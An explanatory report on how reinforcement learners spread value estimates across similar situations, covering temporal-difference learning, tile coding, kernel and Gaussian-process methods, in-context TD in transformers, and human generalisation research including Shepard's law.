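# How reinforcement learning spreads value across similar situations

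## Background: how a reinforcement learner stores and corrects its values

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a single number that arrives after each action. A video game, for example, might give 10 for reaching a coin and 0 for every other move. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to work that out from the rewards. Most agents face far more situations than they could ever practise, so what they learn in one has to carry over to others. In most modern systems, a surprising reward in one situation automatically changes the agent's reward estimates for many others, including some it has never visited.

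A situation, usually called a "state" in the technical literature, is the input the agent uses to judge or act, such as a game screen, a position in a maze or the text of a prompt. The agent chooses actions using its policy, which assigns a probability to each available action in every situation. The agent acts, receives a reward, enters a new situation and acts again, until the game or the trip through the maze ends.

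An action can pay nothing now and a lot later, so the agent needs to look past the next reward. The quantity it tries to make large is the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes on the next step, 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 one step after that. The true value of a situation is the average return that follows from it under the agent's policy, so the same square of a maze is worth more to an agent that heads for the exit than to one that wanders. The agent doesn't know the true value, so it keeps a value estimate, V(s) for situation s, and corrects it with experience.

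### Correcting a table of values

The simplest place to keep value estimates is a table with one number per situation. One way to correct the table is to wait until the episode ends, add up the rewards that followed each situation, and move each estimate towards that total. This is the Monte Carlo method. Temporal-difference learning makes its correction after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ, with δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

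When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives reward r, the target is r + γV(s′), a new estimate of the value of s that uses one more step of experience. The prediction error δ is the target minus the old estimate. It is positive when the outcome was better than the agent had estimated and negative when it was worse. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the error that the agent corrects in each update.

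Suppose an agent walks down a corridor of three squares, A, B and C, and gets a reward of 10 when it steps out of C, which ends the episode. All estimates start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9.

| | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After run 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| After run 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| After run 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| True value | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

On the third run, the learner moves from B to C and receives a reward of 0. At that point V(C) is 7.5 and V(B) is 2.25. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75, so δ = 6.75 − 2.25 = 4.5. The learner adds half of δ to its old estimate, so V(B) becomes 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5.

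The estimate for B rose because the estimate for C had risen, even though no reward has ever come directly after a step out of B. Using the learner's own estimate of the next situation as part of the learning target is called bootstrapping. It lets the effect of a reward spread backwards, by one situation per run in this example. However, the target can be far from the true value. On the second run, the target for B was 4.5, half its true value, because V(C) was also only half its true value. According to *True Online Temporal-Difference Learning* (van Seijen, Mahmood and colleagues, 2015), the full return is an unbiased target but varies a lot from one episode to the next, while a bootstrapped target has some bias, typically has much less variance, and usually gives faster learning.

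The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* uses a drive home to show how Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning differ. A driver leaves the highway and estimates 15 more minutes to get home. Ten minutes later the driver is stuck behind a slow truck and expects another 10. The drive from the highway exit ends up taking 23 minutes. Suppose minutes are treated as rewards, with no discounting and a step size of one half. A Monte Carlo learner waits until it is home, finds an error of 8 minutes and raises its estimate for the highway exit by 4. A temporal-difference learner corrects that estimate as soon as it is behind the truck. Its error there is 10 + 10 − 15 = 5 minutes, so it raises the estimate for the exit by 2.5. The other 3 minutes of delay produce a prediction error one step later, which corrects the estimate for being behind the truck. The errors along the way (5, 3 and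 0) add up to the Monte Carlo error of 8, but temporal-difference learning divides that total among the places where the errors occurred.

Bootstrapping also lets the agent combine experiences from separate trips. Suppose one trip passes through a crossing and reaches the goal, and another passes through the same crossing and falls off a cliff. *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (Greydanus and Olah, 2019) points out that Monte Carlo learning averages only over the trips the agent made, whereas temporal-difference learning in effect averages over every path that can be formed by joining trips where they cross. Both outcomes therefore affect the values of all the squares that lead to the crossing. These effects spread backward through the order of events, regardless of which squares look alike. Each update changes exactly one entry in a table, so what happens at C does not change the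 value of a square that looks just like C but lies in a different corridor.

### Why a table is not enough

A table becomes impractical when there are too many situations to visit. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and an agent that visited a million new ones every second would need about three million years to see them all. A screen of only 64 by 64 black or white dots can show more than 10¹²³³ different pictures. An agent that learns from a camera, or from text that people type, will almost never meet exactly the same input twice, so nearly every table entry it looked up would be blank and it would have no basis for choosing an action.

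The remedy is function approximation. The agent computes its estimates from a limited set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that all situations share, instead of storing one number per situation. This lets it produce an estimate for an input it has never seen. To learn, it uses the same prediction error δ to adjust the parameters so that V(s) moves towards the target. The adjustment also changes the estimates for other situations, because they depend on the same parameters, and this effect is called spread.

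The crudest way to spread value across situations is to put them into groups. If an agent divides a corridor of 1,000 squares into 20 groups of 50 and keeps one value estimate per group, a prediction error on one square changes the estimate for all 50. This helps when the squares in a group are alike, because the agent learns about the other 49 without visiting them. Otherwise, the estimate is a compromise. For example, if two squares with true values of 10 and 2 share an estimate and the agent learns from full returns, the estimate will end up near 6 when the agent visits both equally often, and near 8 when it visits the better one three times as often. More experience won't fix this, because no single number is right for both squares.

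A neural network does the same thing without hard borders between the groups. It has thousands or billions of parameters, and an update at one situation changes the estimate at another according to a similarity weight, or kernel, that depends on the network. This weight can be high for situations that aren't really alike. Greydanus and Olah imagine an agent that treats squares as similar when they are close in a straight line. If a long barrier separates two such squares, an update at one still changes the estimate at the other, even though walking between them takes a long detour. They write that an untrained network may make the same mistake, but it can learn from experience that the two sides have little to do with each other.

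An agent can judge new situations because it uses the same parameters across situations. Those shared parameters also spread each update to other situations, sometimes where the change is unwanted, so preventing the spread entirely would also remove that ability.

### Learning actions directly

So far the agent has only learned to predict. The shortest way from predictions to behaviour is to keep an estimate for each action in each situation and pick the action with the highest one, as a method called Q-learning does. Many agents work differently. A policy-gradient method leaves the estimates aside and adjusts the action probabilities themselves. After the agent takes action a in situation s, the method changes the policy's parameters θ by

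θ ← θ + α · A · ∇ log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability of taking a in s. The gradient term ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest, and A, the advantage, measures how much better than expected the action turned out. If A is positive the action becomes more likely; if it is negative, less likely. "Better than expected" needs an expectation to compare with, and in an actor-critic method a second learned component supplies it. The actor is the policy. The critic is a value estimate of the kind described above, and in the simplest version its prediction error δ serves as the advantage, so the same number corrects the estimate and adjusts the action. Say an agent at a fork is equally likely to turn left or right, turns right, and gets δ = 4.5. With a step size of 0.1, and one adjustable score per action (the standard softmax arrangement), the probability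 of turning right at that fork goes from 50% to about 61%.

The actor is also usually a neural network with shared parameters, so making "right" more likely at one fork makes it more or less likely at others. Everything about how changes spread across situations applies to actions as well as to value estimates.

The most widely used actor-critic method is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how far the probability of an action can move in one round of updates. Most early work on training language models from human feedback used PPO, with the text so far as the situation and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. Since then, many developers have dropped the critic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), for example, uses no value estimates and no bootstrapping. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward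 minus the group's average reward. The original version also divides this by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without that division, if one answer in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 and the others get −0.25 each. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If all four answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

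Both approaches are in use, and neither is better in every setting. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared them in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update drew on few attempts, and GRPO tended to catch up as the batches grew. On mathematics problems, GRPO overtook the most heavily bootstrapped PPO at batches of about 1,000 answers, but only matched the versions that relied less on the critic. On a simulated running robot with long episodes, those lightly bootstrapped versions still did better than GRPO at the largest batch tried, over 65,000 attempts. Critics may also be returning to use in language model training. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, report a recipe that matches or beats a group-based baseline on mathematical reasoning while sampling one answer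 per prompt instead of several. Even in that recipe, the critic is used only during training, and people use only the actor afterwards.

### Two senses of "value"

"Value" can mean an estimate of future reward, V(s), or something the agent acts to bring about, as when people ask what values an AI system has. "Value estimate" is a clearer name for the prediction, and "learned preference" is a clearer name for what a trained agent's choices tend to bring about. The two often go together, but not always.

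*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which an agent's value estimates did not track the reward. The researchers used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left, dodges enemies and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers later put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Across 950 game images, the critic, which estimates value, gave much higher estimates at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

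So far, the actor and critic seem to have learned the same wrong thing. Making the end wall permeable revealed a difference between them. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. An agent that sought out the situations with the highest value estimates would have stopped there, or gone through and come back. Instead, in all 114 cases in which this agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right. Its learned preference was something like "move right", which matched neither the critic's highest estimates nor the designers' goal of getting the coin. This is one game, and the space behind the wall was new to both components, so the size of the mismatch may not carry over to other agents. But one clear case is enough to show that an agent's preferences can't be reliably inferred from its critic alone.

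A mismatch like this can arise because the actor and critic solve different problems. In the three-square corridor above, the right action is the same on every square, so an actor can treat A, B and C as one situation, but the critic has to distinguish them because their values are 8.1, 9 and 10. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that value depends on everything still to come in a level, so it tends to be more specific to that level than the best action is. It also gives an example in which the information sufficient to predict value perfectly isn't enough to choose the right action. The same reward can therefore spread across situations differently in the actor and the critic, even when they share a network, as they do in many systems. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the critic's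 errors dominate training, the shared features may become good for predicting returns but poor for improving the policy.

Reward is similarly ambiguous. Standard theory treats it both as the signal that drives the updates and as the thing the agent is trying to get. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx, in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), argues that these roles are separate in natural agents. When a mouse hears a sound and then finds cheese, the reward raises the value estimate for the sound. On this account, the reward does so as evidence about what is worth pursuing, and isn't itself what the mouse pursues. This claim about animal minds is contested, but the distinction between estimates and preferences in artificial agents doesn't depend on it. A language model that has learned through GRPO alone has no critic, yet it reliably produces some kinds of answer over others. Any account of what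 such a model cares about, including shard theory, has to be an account of its learned preferences.

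## The update rule: how one prediction error changes many estimates

The simplest learner with shared parameters describes each situation with a list of numbers, called features, and computes its value estimate as a weighted sum of them. For a square in a maze, the features might be 1 or 0 for "has a carpet", "has a window" and "is next to a door". If φ(s) is the list of features for situation s, and w is the list of weights, one per feature, then

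V(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Learning changes only the weights. Every square with a carpet uses the same carpet weight, so updating it on one square also changes the value estimates for all the others. The size of that change can be calculated with one line of algebra.

### Feature overlap

Raising the weight wᵢ a little raises V(s) by φᵢ(s) times as much. The direction that raises V(s) fastest is therefore φ(s) itself, and after a prediction error δ at s the learner makes the change

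w ← w + αδφ(s)

Now take any other situation x. Its features are the same as before but the weights are not, so its new estimate is

(w + αδφ(s))·φ(x) = V(x) + αδ φ(s)·φ(x)

The last term, φ(s)·φ(x), determines how the update spreads. Multiplying the two feature lists entry by entry and adding the results measures how much the features of s and x overlap, and the estimate at x shifts in proportion to that overlap. The formula does not include how often the agent has visited x, how accurate V(x) already was, or whether there is any route from s to x.

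Suppose square s has a carpet and a window, x has a carpet and a door, and y has only a door. With α = 0.1, an error of 10 at s raises the carpet weight and the window weight by 1 each, so V(s) rises by 2, V(x) rises by 1 and V(y) does not change. V(s) moves by a fifth of the error instead of a tenth because s has an overlap of 2 with itself. Designers often divide the step size by the number of active features to correct for this. If features can be negative, the overlap between s and x can also be negative, and a positive error at s then lowers V(x).

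A table is the special case in which each situation has its own feature, equal to 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Then φ(s)·φ(x) is 1 when x is s and 0 otherwise, so the formula reduces to the table rule. Grouping squares is equivalent to using one feature per group, so φ(s)·φ(x) is 1 when s and x are in the same group and 0 otherwise.

The spread helps at x if V(x) was also too low, because a modest rise brings it closer to the truth. If V(x) was already right or too high, the same rise makes it worse. Researchers call this effect interference. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Online Attentive Kernel-Based Temporal Difference Learning*, approximate its size as the product of the error at the visited situation, the error at the other one, and the overlap of the two. They point out that the learner can't calculate the error at the other situation without knowing that situation's true value.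 The overlap is the factor a designer can control.

### Circles and tiles

Positions and speeds are continuous, so they need features that cover regions. In coarse coding, the designer lays many overlapping circles over the map, and each circle is a feature that is 1 for points inside it and 0 for points outside. The overlap between two points is then the number of circles that contain both. Larger circles spread an update further, and ellipses spread it further along their length than across their width.

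Tile coding uses overlapping grids to spread each update to nearby points. Each grid, called a tiling, divides the whole space into tiles, so every point lies in exactly one tile per tiling. The designer shifts each tiling by a different fraction of a tile. With n tilings and a step size of 1/(10n), an update moves the estimate at the visited point a tenth of the way to its target, and the estimate at a point that shares half of its tiles moves half as far.

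Suppose a corridor is covered by four tilings, each with tiles eight squares wide and each shifted two squares from the one before. A tile border then falls every two squares, so squares that are two apart have one border between them and share three of their four tiles. Squares four apart share two tiles, squares six apart share one, and squares eight or more apart share none. An error of 10 at one square therefore changes that square's estimate by 1, and changes the estimates two, four, six and eight squares away by 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.

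The precision of the final estimates depends on the distance between tile borders, not on the width of the tiles. In this corridor the tiles are eight squares wide, but there is a border every two squares, and the learner can give different values to the squares on either side of any border. A single tiling of two-square tiles would be equally precise, but each update would change only the two squares in one tile. Sherstov and Stone (2005) proved in *Function Approximation via Tile Coding* that, in one dimension, evenly shifted tilings with the same ratio of tile width to number of tilings can represent exactly the same set of value functions. Changing the number of tilings while keeping that ratio fixed therefore affects only how the learner reaches its estimates.

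Sherstov and Stone measured the effect in a small grid world with a start, a goal and an abyss. On each move the learner chose a direction and a number p between 0 and 1, which determined how likely the move was to go the intended way. The tiles covered only p, so updates did not spread between cells or directions. They compared one, three and six tilings, with tiles 0.04, 0.12 and 0.24 wide respectively, which kept the precision fixed at 0.04. Each curve averaged at least 100 runs.

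When falling into the abyss carried a penalty of 100, the learners with wider tiles did better in the first few hundred episodes. One fall lowered the estimates for a range of nearby p values, so the learner didn't have to fall again at each of them to learn that the direction was bad. When the only reward was at the goal, wider tiles gave no benefit at a step size of α = 0.5, some at 0.1 and more at 0.05. This is because each estimate takes many updates to build up when the steps are small, and with wider tiles some of those updates came from visits to neighbouring p values.

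The order later reversed. From about episode 55,000, in the version where the abyss carries a penalty, one tiling did best and six did worst, though by then the gaps were a few percentage points at most. Sherstov and Stone explain that once the learner has ranked good and bad actions correctly, spreading updates no longer helps, but updates at one p value still disturb the estimates at others. So even on the same problem, the best width depends on how much experience the learner has.

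The shape of the tiles matters too. If a designer covers a room only with horizontal and vertical stripes, the learner can't single out one spot, because whatever it learns there also changes its estimates for the whole row and column. Small rectangular tiles fix this, but covering the space can take many of them. *Fuzzy Tiling Activations* (2019) notes that tile coding can scale exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten tiles per input, two inputs need 100 tiles and six need a million. Tile coding has a good record on small problems. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton (1995) presented successful examples of sparse coarse coding, a year after Boyan and Moore reported a series of failures with function approximation on simple control problems.

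### From features to kernels

In the formula for the spread, the features appear only through the overlap φ(s)·φ(x). The designer can therefore skip the features and choose the overlap directly, as a similarity weight K(x, s). The update becomes

V(x) ← V(x) + αδK(x, s), for every x

This is kernel temporal-difference learning. K has to be symmetric and derivable from some list of features, which may be infinitely long. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two situations and σ sets the width. With σ = 2 squares, the weight is 0.88 one square away, 0.61 two squares away and 0.14 four squares away.

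In an example with three situations, K(A,B) = 0.6, K(A,C) = 0.1 and K(B,C) = 0.3, and each situation has weight 1 with itself. All estimates start at 0 and α is 0.5. The agent visits A and the episode ends with a reward of 1, so the prediction error is 1. V(A) rises by 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5, V(B) by 0.5 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.3 and V(C) by 0.5 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.05. The estimate for B has risen even though the agent has never visited B. Next the agent visits C, and that episode ends with a reward of −1. V(C) was 0.05, so the error is −1.05. Each estimate then changes by half of that error, −0.525, times the situation's weight with C.

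| | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After a reward of 1 at A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| After a reward of −1 at C | 0.45 | 0.14 | −0.48 |

The whole history of this learner fits into one expression, V(x) = 0.5 K(x, A) − 0.525 K(x, C). The same holds after any number of updates. If the estimates start at zero, then

V(x) = α₁δ₁K(x, s₁) + α₂δ₂K(x, s₂) + …

with one term for each visit, where αₖ and δₖ are the step size and the error on that visit. The estimate for a situation the agent has never seen is a sum of old surprises, each weighted by how similar the place where it happened is. Berthier, Kobeissi and Bach (2022), in *A Non-asymptotic Analysis of Non-parametric Temporal-Difference Learning*, set out this general form and show that it contains the earlier cases. A kernel that is 1 for identical situations and 0 otherwise gives the table, and a kernel built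 from a finite list of features gives the weighted sum.

A sum with one term per visit grows with every visit, so practical versions keep a limited set of stored situations, called a dictionary. In Yang and colleagues' version, the learner adds a new situation only if it differs enough from those already stored. With a Gaussian kernel and a threshold of 0.2, for example, it skips any situation that has a weight of 0.9 or more with a stored one.

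Spread of this kind doesn't have to leave a permanent error, as a shared group estimate does. If the weight between two squares is below 1, the learner can separate their estimates through repeated corrections. Berthier and colleagues proved that if the kernel is flexible enough to approximate any ordinary value function, a regularised form of the algorithm, which pulls all estimates slightly towards zero, converges to the true values on average. The speed depends on how smooth the true value function is by the kernel's standards. Their proof covers an agent that follows a fixed policy and learns from the situations this policy visits. It doesn't cover learning from another policy's experience, where the estimates can grow without limit. The result also concerns the long run, and an agent that acts before its estimates converge uses whatever values have spread so far.

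The same algebra works for an actor that computes its score for each action as a weighted sum of features. In the earlier example of a fork, an advantage of 4.5 raised the probability of turning right from 50% to about 61%. Suppose the actor has also been turning right half the time at a second fork, which has a similarity weight of 0.6 with the first. The scores at the second fork shift 0.6 times as far, so the probability of turning right there rises to about 57%. With a similarity weight of 0.1, it would rise to about 51%.

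### Averaging stored outcomes

Kernel temporal-difference learning adds up contributions from similar situations, so an estimate can exceed the value of any of them. Suppose situations P and Q have a similarity weight of 0 with each other and 0.7 with a third situation, X. The agent visits P and Q, but never X, until both estimates reach their true value of 10. The estimate for X is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 14, although no outcome has been better than 10.

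An older family of methods rules this out by averaging. In the kernel-based reinforcement learning of Ormoneit and Sen, from 2002, the learner collects a batch of transitions for each action. Each transition consists of a situation sᵢ, the reward rᵢ that followed and the next situation s′ᵢ. As *Practical Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2014) explains, these samples become a small model of the world, with as many states as there are transitions, which ordinary planning methods can solve. The estimate for taking action a in any situation x is

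Q(x, a) = Σᵢ κ(x, sᵢ) [rᵢ + γV(s′ᵢ)]

where the sum runs over the stored transitions for a, and V(s′ᵢ) is the estimate for the best action in s′ᵢ. The weights are κ(x, sᵢ) = K(x, sᵢ) / Σⱼ K(x, sⱼ), so they add up to one. Huang (2015), in *Learning Efficient Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, describes the result as a convex combination of observed values, which means that it can never lie outside the range of the stored targets. For X above, the average of 10 and 10 is 10.

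The drawback of averaging is that only relative similarity counts, so the learner extrapolates strongly until it has more than one outcome to compare. If it has stored only a reward of 1 at A, that outcome receives all the weight everywhere, and the estimate is 1 at B and even at C, which barely resembles A. Once it has also stored a reward of 0 at C, the estimates become 0.91 at A, 0.67 at B and 0.09 at C. An additive learner's estimates instead start at zero and move away from it only as far as the similarity warrants.

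*Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a version between the two. It adds a constant β to the denominator, so the weights sum to slightly less than one, which pulls the estimates towards zero where the agent has little relevant experience. The denominator itself is a "generalized count" of past visits to x, in which each visit to a similar situation counts as a fraction of a visit. In the table, β is 0.1.

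| Estimates after one reward of 1 at A | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive update, α = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Average of stored outcomes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average with β = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.5 |

Averaging also makes bootstrapping safer. Suppose two copies of a learner have the same stored transitions but different initial estimates, which differ by at most 10 anywhere. With γ = 0.9, their targets differ by at most 9, and averages of those targets, taken with the same weights, also differ by at most 9. Each round shrinks the gap by at least a tenth, so both copies converge to the same estimates. An update with this property is called a contraction. In 1995, Geoffrey Gordon described a general class of such methods, which he called averagers. *A Kernel Loss for Solving the Bellman Equation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2019) lists that work among the "rather restricted cases" in which the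 contraction survives function approximation. Additive methods have no such general guarantee, because they can amplify a difference as they spread it.

An averager can converge to inaccurate estimates. With a very wide kernel, for example, it converges to nearly the same estimate everywhere. Ormoneit and Sen's guarantee requires the number of stored transitions to grow while the kernel narrows at a suitable rate. Under those conditions, the probability of choosing a suboptimal action falls to zero. Duan, Wang and Wainwright (2021), in *Optimal policy evaluation using kernel-based temporal difference methods*, call this approach local averaging and classify its guarantees as asymptotic, meaning that they describe the limit of unlimited data rather than the error after a particular number of samples. Duan and colleagues prove error bounds for finite samples, but for a different method, which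 uses additive kernels and solves for all the estimates at once.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

After the reward at A, the additive learner's estimate for C is 0.05. The estimate would be the same if the agent had visited C a thousand times and found that it was worth 0.05. Gaussian-process temporal-difference learning, which Engel and colleagues introduced in 2003 and extended in 2005, also tracks how uncertain each estimate is.

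The method treats the true value function as an unknown about which the learner has beliefs. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, explains that this separates two kinds of uncertainty, the randomness of the rewards themselves and the learner's ignorance of how the world works. The kernel now has a second meaning. *Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Using Gaussian Process* (2018) describes it as a choice that reflects prior beliefs about how values are correlated, so K(A,B) = 0.6 means that, before any experience, learning that A is better than expected is a reason to expect more of B too. Each reward then serves as a noisy measurement of the difference between two neighbouring values:

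r = V(s) − γV(s′) + noise

Bayes's rule combines the measurements with the prior beliefs and gives a mean and a variance for every situation. The mean is again a weighted sum of kernels centred on visited situations.

In the example, the episode ends at A with a reward of 1, so the reward measures V(A) directly. If the noise has variance 1, the new mean at any x is K(x, A) / (1 + 1), which is 0.5 at A, 0.3 at B and 0.05 at C. The additive update gave the same values with α = 0.5, so for this first visit, choosing a step size amounts to assuming how noisy rewards are. The Gaussian process also gives the variance of each estimate, which measures how uncertain the learner still is. The variances started at 1 and are now 0.5 at A, 0.82 at B and 0.995 at C.

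If A gives a reward of 1 again on the next visit, the additive learner corrects half of the remaining error and reaches 0.75. The Gaussian process reaches 0.67, because it weighs the new reward against the evidence it already has. Before any experience, an error of 1 at B would have moved the Gaussian process's mean at A by 0.3. After one visit to A, the same error moves it by only about 0.16, because the learner now has evidence about A that doesn't depend on B. The additive rule with a fixed step size and kernel would move V(A) by 0.3 for an error of 1 at B, whether on the first visit to B or the thousandth, however well the agent knew A by then.

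The reliability of these variances depends on the kernel. If K treats two rooms on opposite sides of a wall as nearly the same, visiting one will make the variance for the other small, even if their values differ. *Robust and Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning Using An Ensemble of Gaussian Processes* (2021) guards against a bad choice of kernel by running several Gaussian processes with different priors and adjusting their weights as rewards come in, so the data help select the kernel.

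### A kernel update without any change of weights

All the learners so far store what they have learned in weights or samples. *One for All* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can carry out kernel temporal-difference learning on experience in its input, without changing its weights.

The construction relies on attention, which moves information between positions in a transformer's input. Attention compares each position with the others and adds to it a sum of their contents, weighted by how well they match. These weights can serve as similarity weights. He and colleagues use the weight exp(x·y/τ), which is a valid kernel, where x and y are two situations written as lists of numbers and τ is a constant called the temperature.

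The input has one column per transition, containing a situation, the situation that followed it and a prediction error. All estimates start at 0, so each initial error is the reward. Every layer has two attention components, called heads. One computes how much a kernel update based on all the errors in the input would raise the estimate for the column's own situation, and subtracts that from the column's error. The other computes how much the update would raise the estimate for the next situation, multiplies that by γ and adds it to the error. The result is the new prediction error, so each layer performs one round of learning and 30 layers perform 30. A last column contains the situation whose value the user wants to know, and the network's output for that column, with the sign reversed, is the estimate. It is off by the same constant for every situation, which doesn't affect comparisons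 between them. He and colleagues prove that one set of weights does this for any sequence of experience of a given length.

In a synthetic test with a two-dimensional map, the network reproduced the shape of the true value function from 32 sampled transitions, with an average error of 0.00034 after the researchers removed the constant offset. They also tested it on five families of simulated robot-arm tasks, such as picking up an object or pressing a button. Prediction errors fell in all five, but the test covered only the early part of each episode because values change too abruptly across the full range of situations. A purely linear transformer did poorly on the same tasks.

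This proves that a transformer can work this way, which is much weaker than evidence that trained language models do. He and colleagues set the attention weights by hand and let training adjust only the size of each layer's step. The network predicts values under a fixed policy and doesn't choose actions. Standard attention also scales its weights to sum to one, which would make each layer average the errors in the input instead of adding them up. Still, the construction suggests that an account of spread that looks only at training could be incomplete. A reward described in a model's input could immediately change its estimates for similar situations, and the change would disappear when the input was removed.

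Here too, the kernel limits what the learner can do. The researchers trained the step sizes on one family of tasks and applied the network to the others. It worked well across four of them but failed on button pressing, which needed a substantially different temperature. The network could learn new values from its input, but its temperature and its measure of which situations were alike stayed fixed.

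## What makes two situations similar to the learner

So far this report has assumed similarity weights of 0.6 between A and B and 0.1 between A and C. With different weights, the same reward would have raised different estimates. A learner can get its weights from a distance between situations, from the futures they lead to, from the gradients of a neural network, or from structure it has learned in the task. Each method makes the learner treat some situations as alike when they aren't.

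### Distance in a psychological space

A Gaussian kernel needs a measure of distance, which someone has to choose. Counting squares works for a maze. The distance between two tones or two faces is less clear, because people compare their perceptions of the stimuli rather than the stimuli themselves. *The probabilistic and dynamic nature of perception in human generalization behavior* points out that these perceptions differ between people and even within one person over time.

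Psychologists estimate how similar two stimuli are to a person or animal by recording how often the subject responds to one as if it were the other. A statistical method called multidimensional scaling then arranges the stimuli on a map, placing those that subjects often confuse close together. The distance between two stimuli on this map is their psychological distance.

In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a universal law of generalisation. It states that the probability of extending a learned response from one stimulus to another falls roughly exponentially with the psychological distance between them. Researchers infer these distances from the responses themselves, so some decline with distance is close to guaranteed. Surprisingly, though, the decline had the same shape across different species and kinds of stimulus.

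Shepard also argued that any sensible learner should generalise this way. Suppose an animal eats an unfamiliar plant and falls ill. Other plants of the same kind will also be poisonous, but the animal doesn't know how varied the kind is. Shepard called the set of stimuli that share a consequence a "consequential region". Shepard and Kannappan restate the argument in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*. The animal knows only that the region includes the plant it ate, and has to estimate the probability that the region also includes the next plant it finds.

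The calculation is short if plants vary along a single line. A region of length L that includes the first plant, and is otherwise placed at random, also includes a plant at distance d with probability 1 − d/L, or 0 if d is greater than L. With a length of 4 and a distance of 1, the probability is 3/4. The animal doesn't know L, so it has to average over all lengths. If it knows only that regions have an average length m, the assumption that adds the least further information (the maximum-entropy prior) gives length L a probability density of e^(−L/m)/m. A longer region was also more likely to include the first plant, so its weight goes up in proportion to L. The average is then

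g(d) = ∫ (1 − d/L) · (L/m²) e^(−L/m) dL = e^(−d/m), with L running from d to infinity

With m = 5, generalisation is 0.82 at a distance of 1, 0.37 at 5 and 0.14 at 10. Shepard and Kannappan write that other reasonable assumptions about region size give nearly the same curve.

Shepard's argument covers a learner that knows about only one stimulus. He noted that rewarding some stimuli and not others could produce generalization curves with many other shapes.

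### Rules as well as similarity

People often generalise from a rule instead of from similarity, and the two can lead to opposite predictions. Lee, Wills and Schlegelmilch (2026), in *Is Generalization General?*, taught people that one shade of grey went with a made-up label and that another did not. The participants then judged eight shades, six of them new. Someone who relies on similarity rates the labelled shade highest and the shades on either side of it lower. Someone who has noticed that the labelled shade was the lighter of the two may conclude that lighter shades are more likely to have the label, and rate the lightest shade highest even though they have never seen it before.

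Earlier experiments had found both patterns among people doing the same task, and each person's pattern usually matched what they said they had learned. Lee and colleagues tested whether the curves also depend on what people think they are learning. Some participants predicted an outcome, and others sorted the same shades into categories. In the first experiment, with 277 people analysed, the curves were largely similar once both groups answered the same kind of test question. The second experiment, with 245 people, found some differences. The results are decent support for Shepard's idea that generalisation has common properties across tasks, but the exponential curve alone doesn't describe everyone.

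The difference between the two strategies is clearest outside the range of past experience. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* (Herzog and Goldwater, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people learned to predict one number from another. The relationship was V-shaped, and training covered only inputs near the bottom of the V. Everyone could fill in the gaps between training examples. Outside the training range, some participants continued the arms of the V upward, while others gave flat predictions within the range of outputs they had seen. Herzog and Goldwater gave people five tasks that separate the two strategies and found a general tendency towards one or the other, unrelated to working memory. They don't regard this tendency as a fixed trait, since simple prompts can shift people's strategy.

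The flat predictions resemble those of a learner that averages stored outcomes, since an average can't fall outside the range of its data. But a learner that uses kernels can also continue a trend. With the kernel K(x, y) = xy, the learner assumes a straight line through zero. If x is the darkness of a shade on a scale from 1 to 8, an update at shade 6 changes the estimate there in proportion to 6 × 6 = 36 and the estimate at shade 8 in proportion to 8 × 6 = 48. The biggest change happens at the extreme, as it does for the people who follow a rule. The "similarity weight" here is larger between shades 6 and 8 than between shade 6 and itself, so it doesn't match what people ordinarily mean by similarity.

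Wu, Meder and Schulz (2024), in *Unifying principles of generalization*, review the long dispute between rule-based and similarity-based accounts and conclude that models combining the two have largely settled it. Shepard's argument already combines them, in a way. Each candidate region is a rule ("everything from here to here is poisonous"), and averaging over many such rules gives a smooth curve. Gaussian processes start from similarities instead, but a designer can add or multiply kernels to express a rule-like expectation, such as a steady rise with a seasonal cycle on top.

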